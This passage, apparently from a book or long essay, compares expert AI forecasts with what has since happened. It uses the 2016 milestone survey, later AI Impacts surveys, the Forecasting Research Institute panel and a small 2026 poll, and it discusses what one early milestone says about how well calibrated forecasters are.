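People are much harder to replace than horses because they can do many kinds of paid work. A ploughman who lost his job to a tractor could drive a lorry or keep accounts. As long as some valuable steps require people, pay for those steps may even rise, according to the weak-links argument. People, unlike horses, also own the machines and vote on the rules. The comparison with horses becomes much closer if machines can do nearly everything employers pay people to do, so it cannot be used as evidence that they will be able to.

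### Forecasts of a robot runner

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey covered forecasts for 32 milestones, including a two-legged robot that could beat the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets. The 28 researchers who answered that question gave it a 50% chance within 11.8 years, or by about spring 2028.

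Something very close to this happened in April 2026, when a humanoid robot ran the Beijing half marathon faster than the human world record. At its average speed, it would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, while the fastest men need about 12 and a half. The distance was different and the robot's team knew the route, but since it kept up that speed for 21 kilometres, it could presumably do so over 5.

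The forecast was therefore about two years too late over a 12-year period, which is quite accurate. A forecaster who had looked only at the first Beijing humanoid half marathon, in April 2025, might have done worse. The winning robot took about two hours and 40 minutes, more than three times as long as the winner a year later.

The same survey was much less accurate about some other milestones.

| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Date of 50% chance | What happened |
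|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | early 2022 | not achieved by that date |
| Write a history essay that would get a high grade at secondary school | 2026 | about 2023 |
| Two-legged robot beats the fastest runners over 5 km | 2028 | in effect, April 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates | 2050 | about 2025 |
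| Routinely choose and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | about 2060 | partly, by 2026 |

The evidence for the essay is GPT-4's top grade on the American Advanced Placement exam in US history in 2023. For the Putnam, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student had scored 90. The last row is harder to judge. *From AGI to ASI* mentions that OpenAI has used AI to produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. But a correct proof may not be interesting enough for a top journal, and the milestone also requires AI to choose the theorems.

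Laundry may still be unsolved, given how slowly Aitu's sewing robot handled cloth in spring 2026, though sewing is a different job from folding.

The researchers had expected machines to succeed at laundry first, then running, then the Putnam mathematics competition, but machines succeeded at the Putnam and running before laundry. They seem to have judged how hard each task would be for machines by how much effort it takes people, the mistake Moravec had described nearly three decades earlier.

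### Forecasts for all tasks

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeated the survey three times. The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents must ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and assume that science continues without major disruption. They must also consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

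Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain how the group combines the answers:

1. Each person gives three points, such as the years by which the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%.
2. The group fits a smooth curve of probability over time to those points.
3. It averages everyone's curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Some respondents are instead asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The figures for the fourth survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

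| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight and a half years, the expected wait until machines can do all tasks fell from 45 years to 18. But in the latest survey the dates for all tasks and all occupations are still 56 years apart, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on either date. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

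Grace and colleagues don't know why. The occupation question comes after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and thinking through examples may make people more cautious. Respondents may also be more likely to remember physical work when they think of occupations. A task that machines do poorly may be easier to overlook when people consider "tasks" in the abstract than when they picture a job.

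Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for each probability expected all tasks to be feasible in 17 years, while those asked to give a probability for each year expected this to take 34. Neither version is known to be more accurate, so the survey team gives them equal weight.

The fourth survey also has a limited sample. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less. Respondents answered in December 2024, before they could have seen any of the models or robots of 2025 and 2026, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

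More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel. The institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction.

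These dates are conditional on arrival before 2100, so they are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts. If there is an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is only about 40%. The panel gave later dates than the AI Impacts respondents, even though its definition excludes physical work and should be easier to meet. The choice of respondents and the way the question is asked seem to affect the dates at least as much as the definition does.

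*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. A reader replied that the institute had probably misreported the answers to this question.

A much smaller poll in October 2026 found researchers divided. The technology publication Cybernews asked 103 of them about AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said such AI already existed, while 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the 22% figure could be off by about eight percentage points because the poll was so small.

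### What one milestone reveals about forecasters

If forecasters are well calibrated, about half of all milestones will arrive before the date by which they were given a 50% chance of arriving. One early robot runner is therefore compatible with good forecasting, and is only weak evidence that forecasters are too cautious. Suppose forecasters are equally likely to be well calibrated or so cautious that 80% of their milestones come early. One early milestone would raise the chance that they are too cautious from 50% to 62%, while eight early milestones out of ten would raise it to 87%.

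That calculation assumes the milestones are independent, but many are not. Language models made essay writing, translation and simple programming feasible for machines within a few years of one another, so counting these as three separate surprises would exaggerate the forecasters' error.

Counting only the milestones that have already happened is also misleading, because a milestone that researchers expected in 2050 can be early by now but cannot yet be late. The fairest test uses milestones whose dates have passed. In 2016, researchers expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, so more than half of those 20 should have happened by mid-2026 if the forecasts were well calibrated. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the survey "just right" overall about six years after it was taken, before the largest surprises in mathematics, but reported difficulty deciding whether some milestones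 had been met.

The forecasting errors in mathematics are more informative than the robot race because they were so large. Researchers also seem to have been slow to learn from earlier progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their average date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but their date for publishable theorems hardly moved, and in 2023 they still expected that milestone to take about 22 years. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced fastest. People may be too aware of the difficulties in their own field, or may prefer to think it will be the last.

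Even so, the forecast dates for all tasks may not be too late by as much as those for mathematics, because machines will meet that definition only when they can do the last and most difficult task. A model that wins the Putnam 25 years earlier than forecast brings that date forward only if it also helps people build machines that can do the remaining tasks, such as folding shirts.
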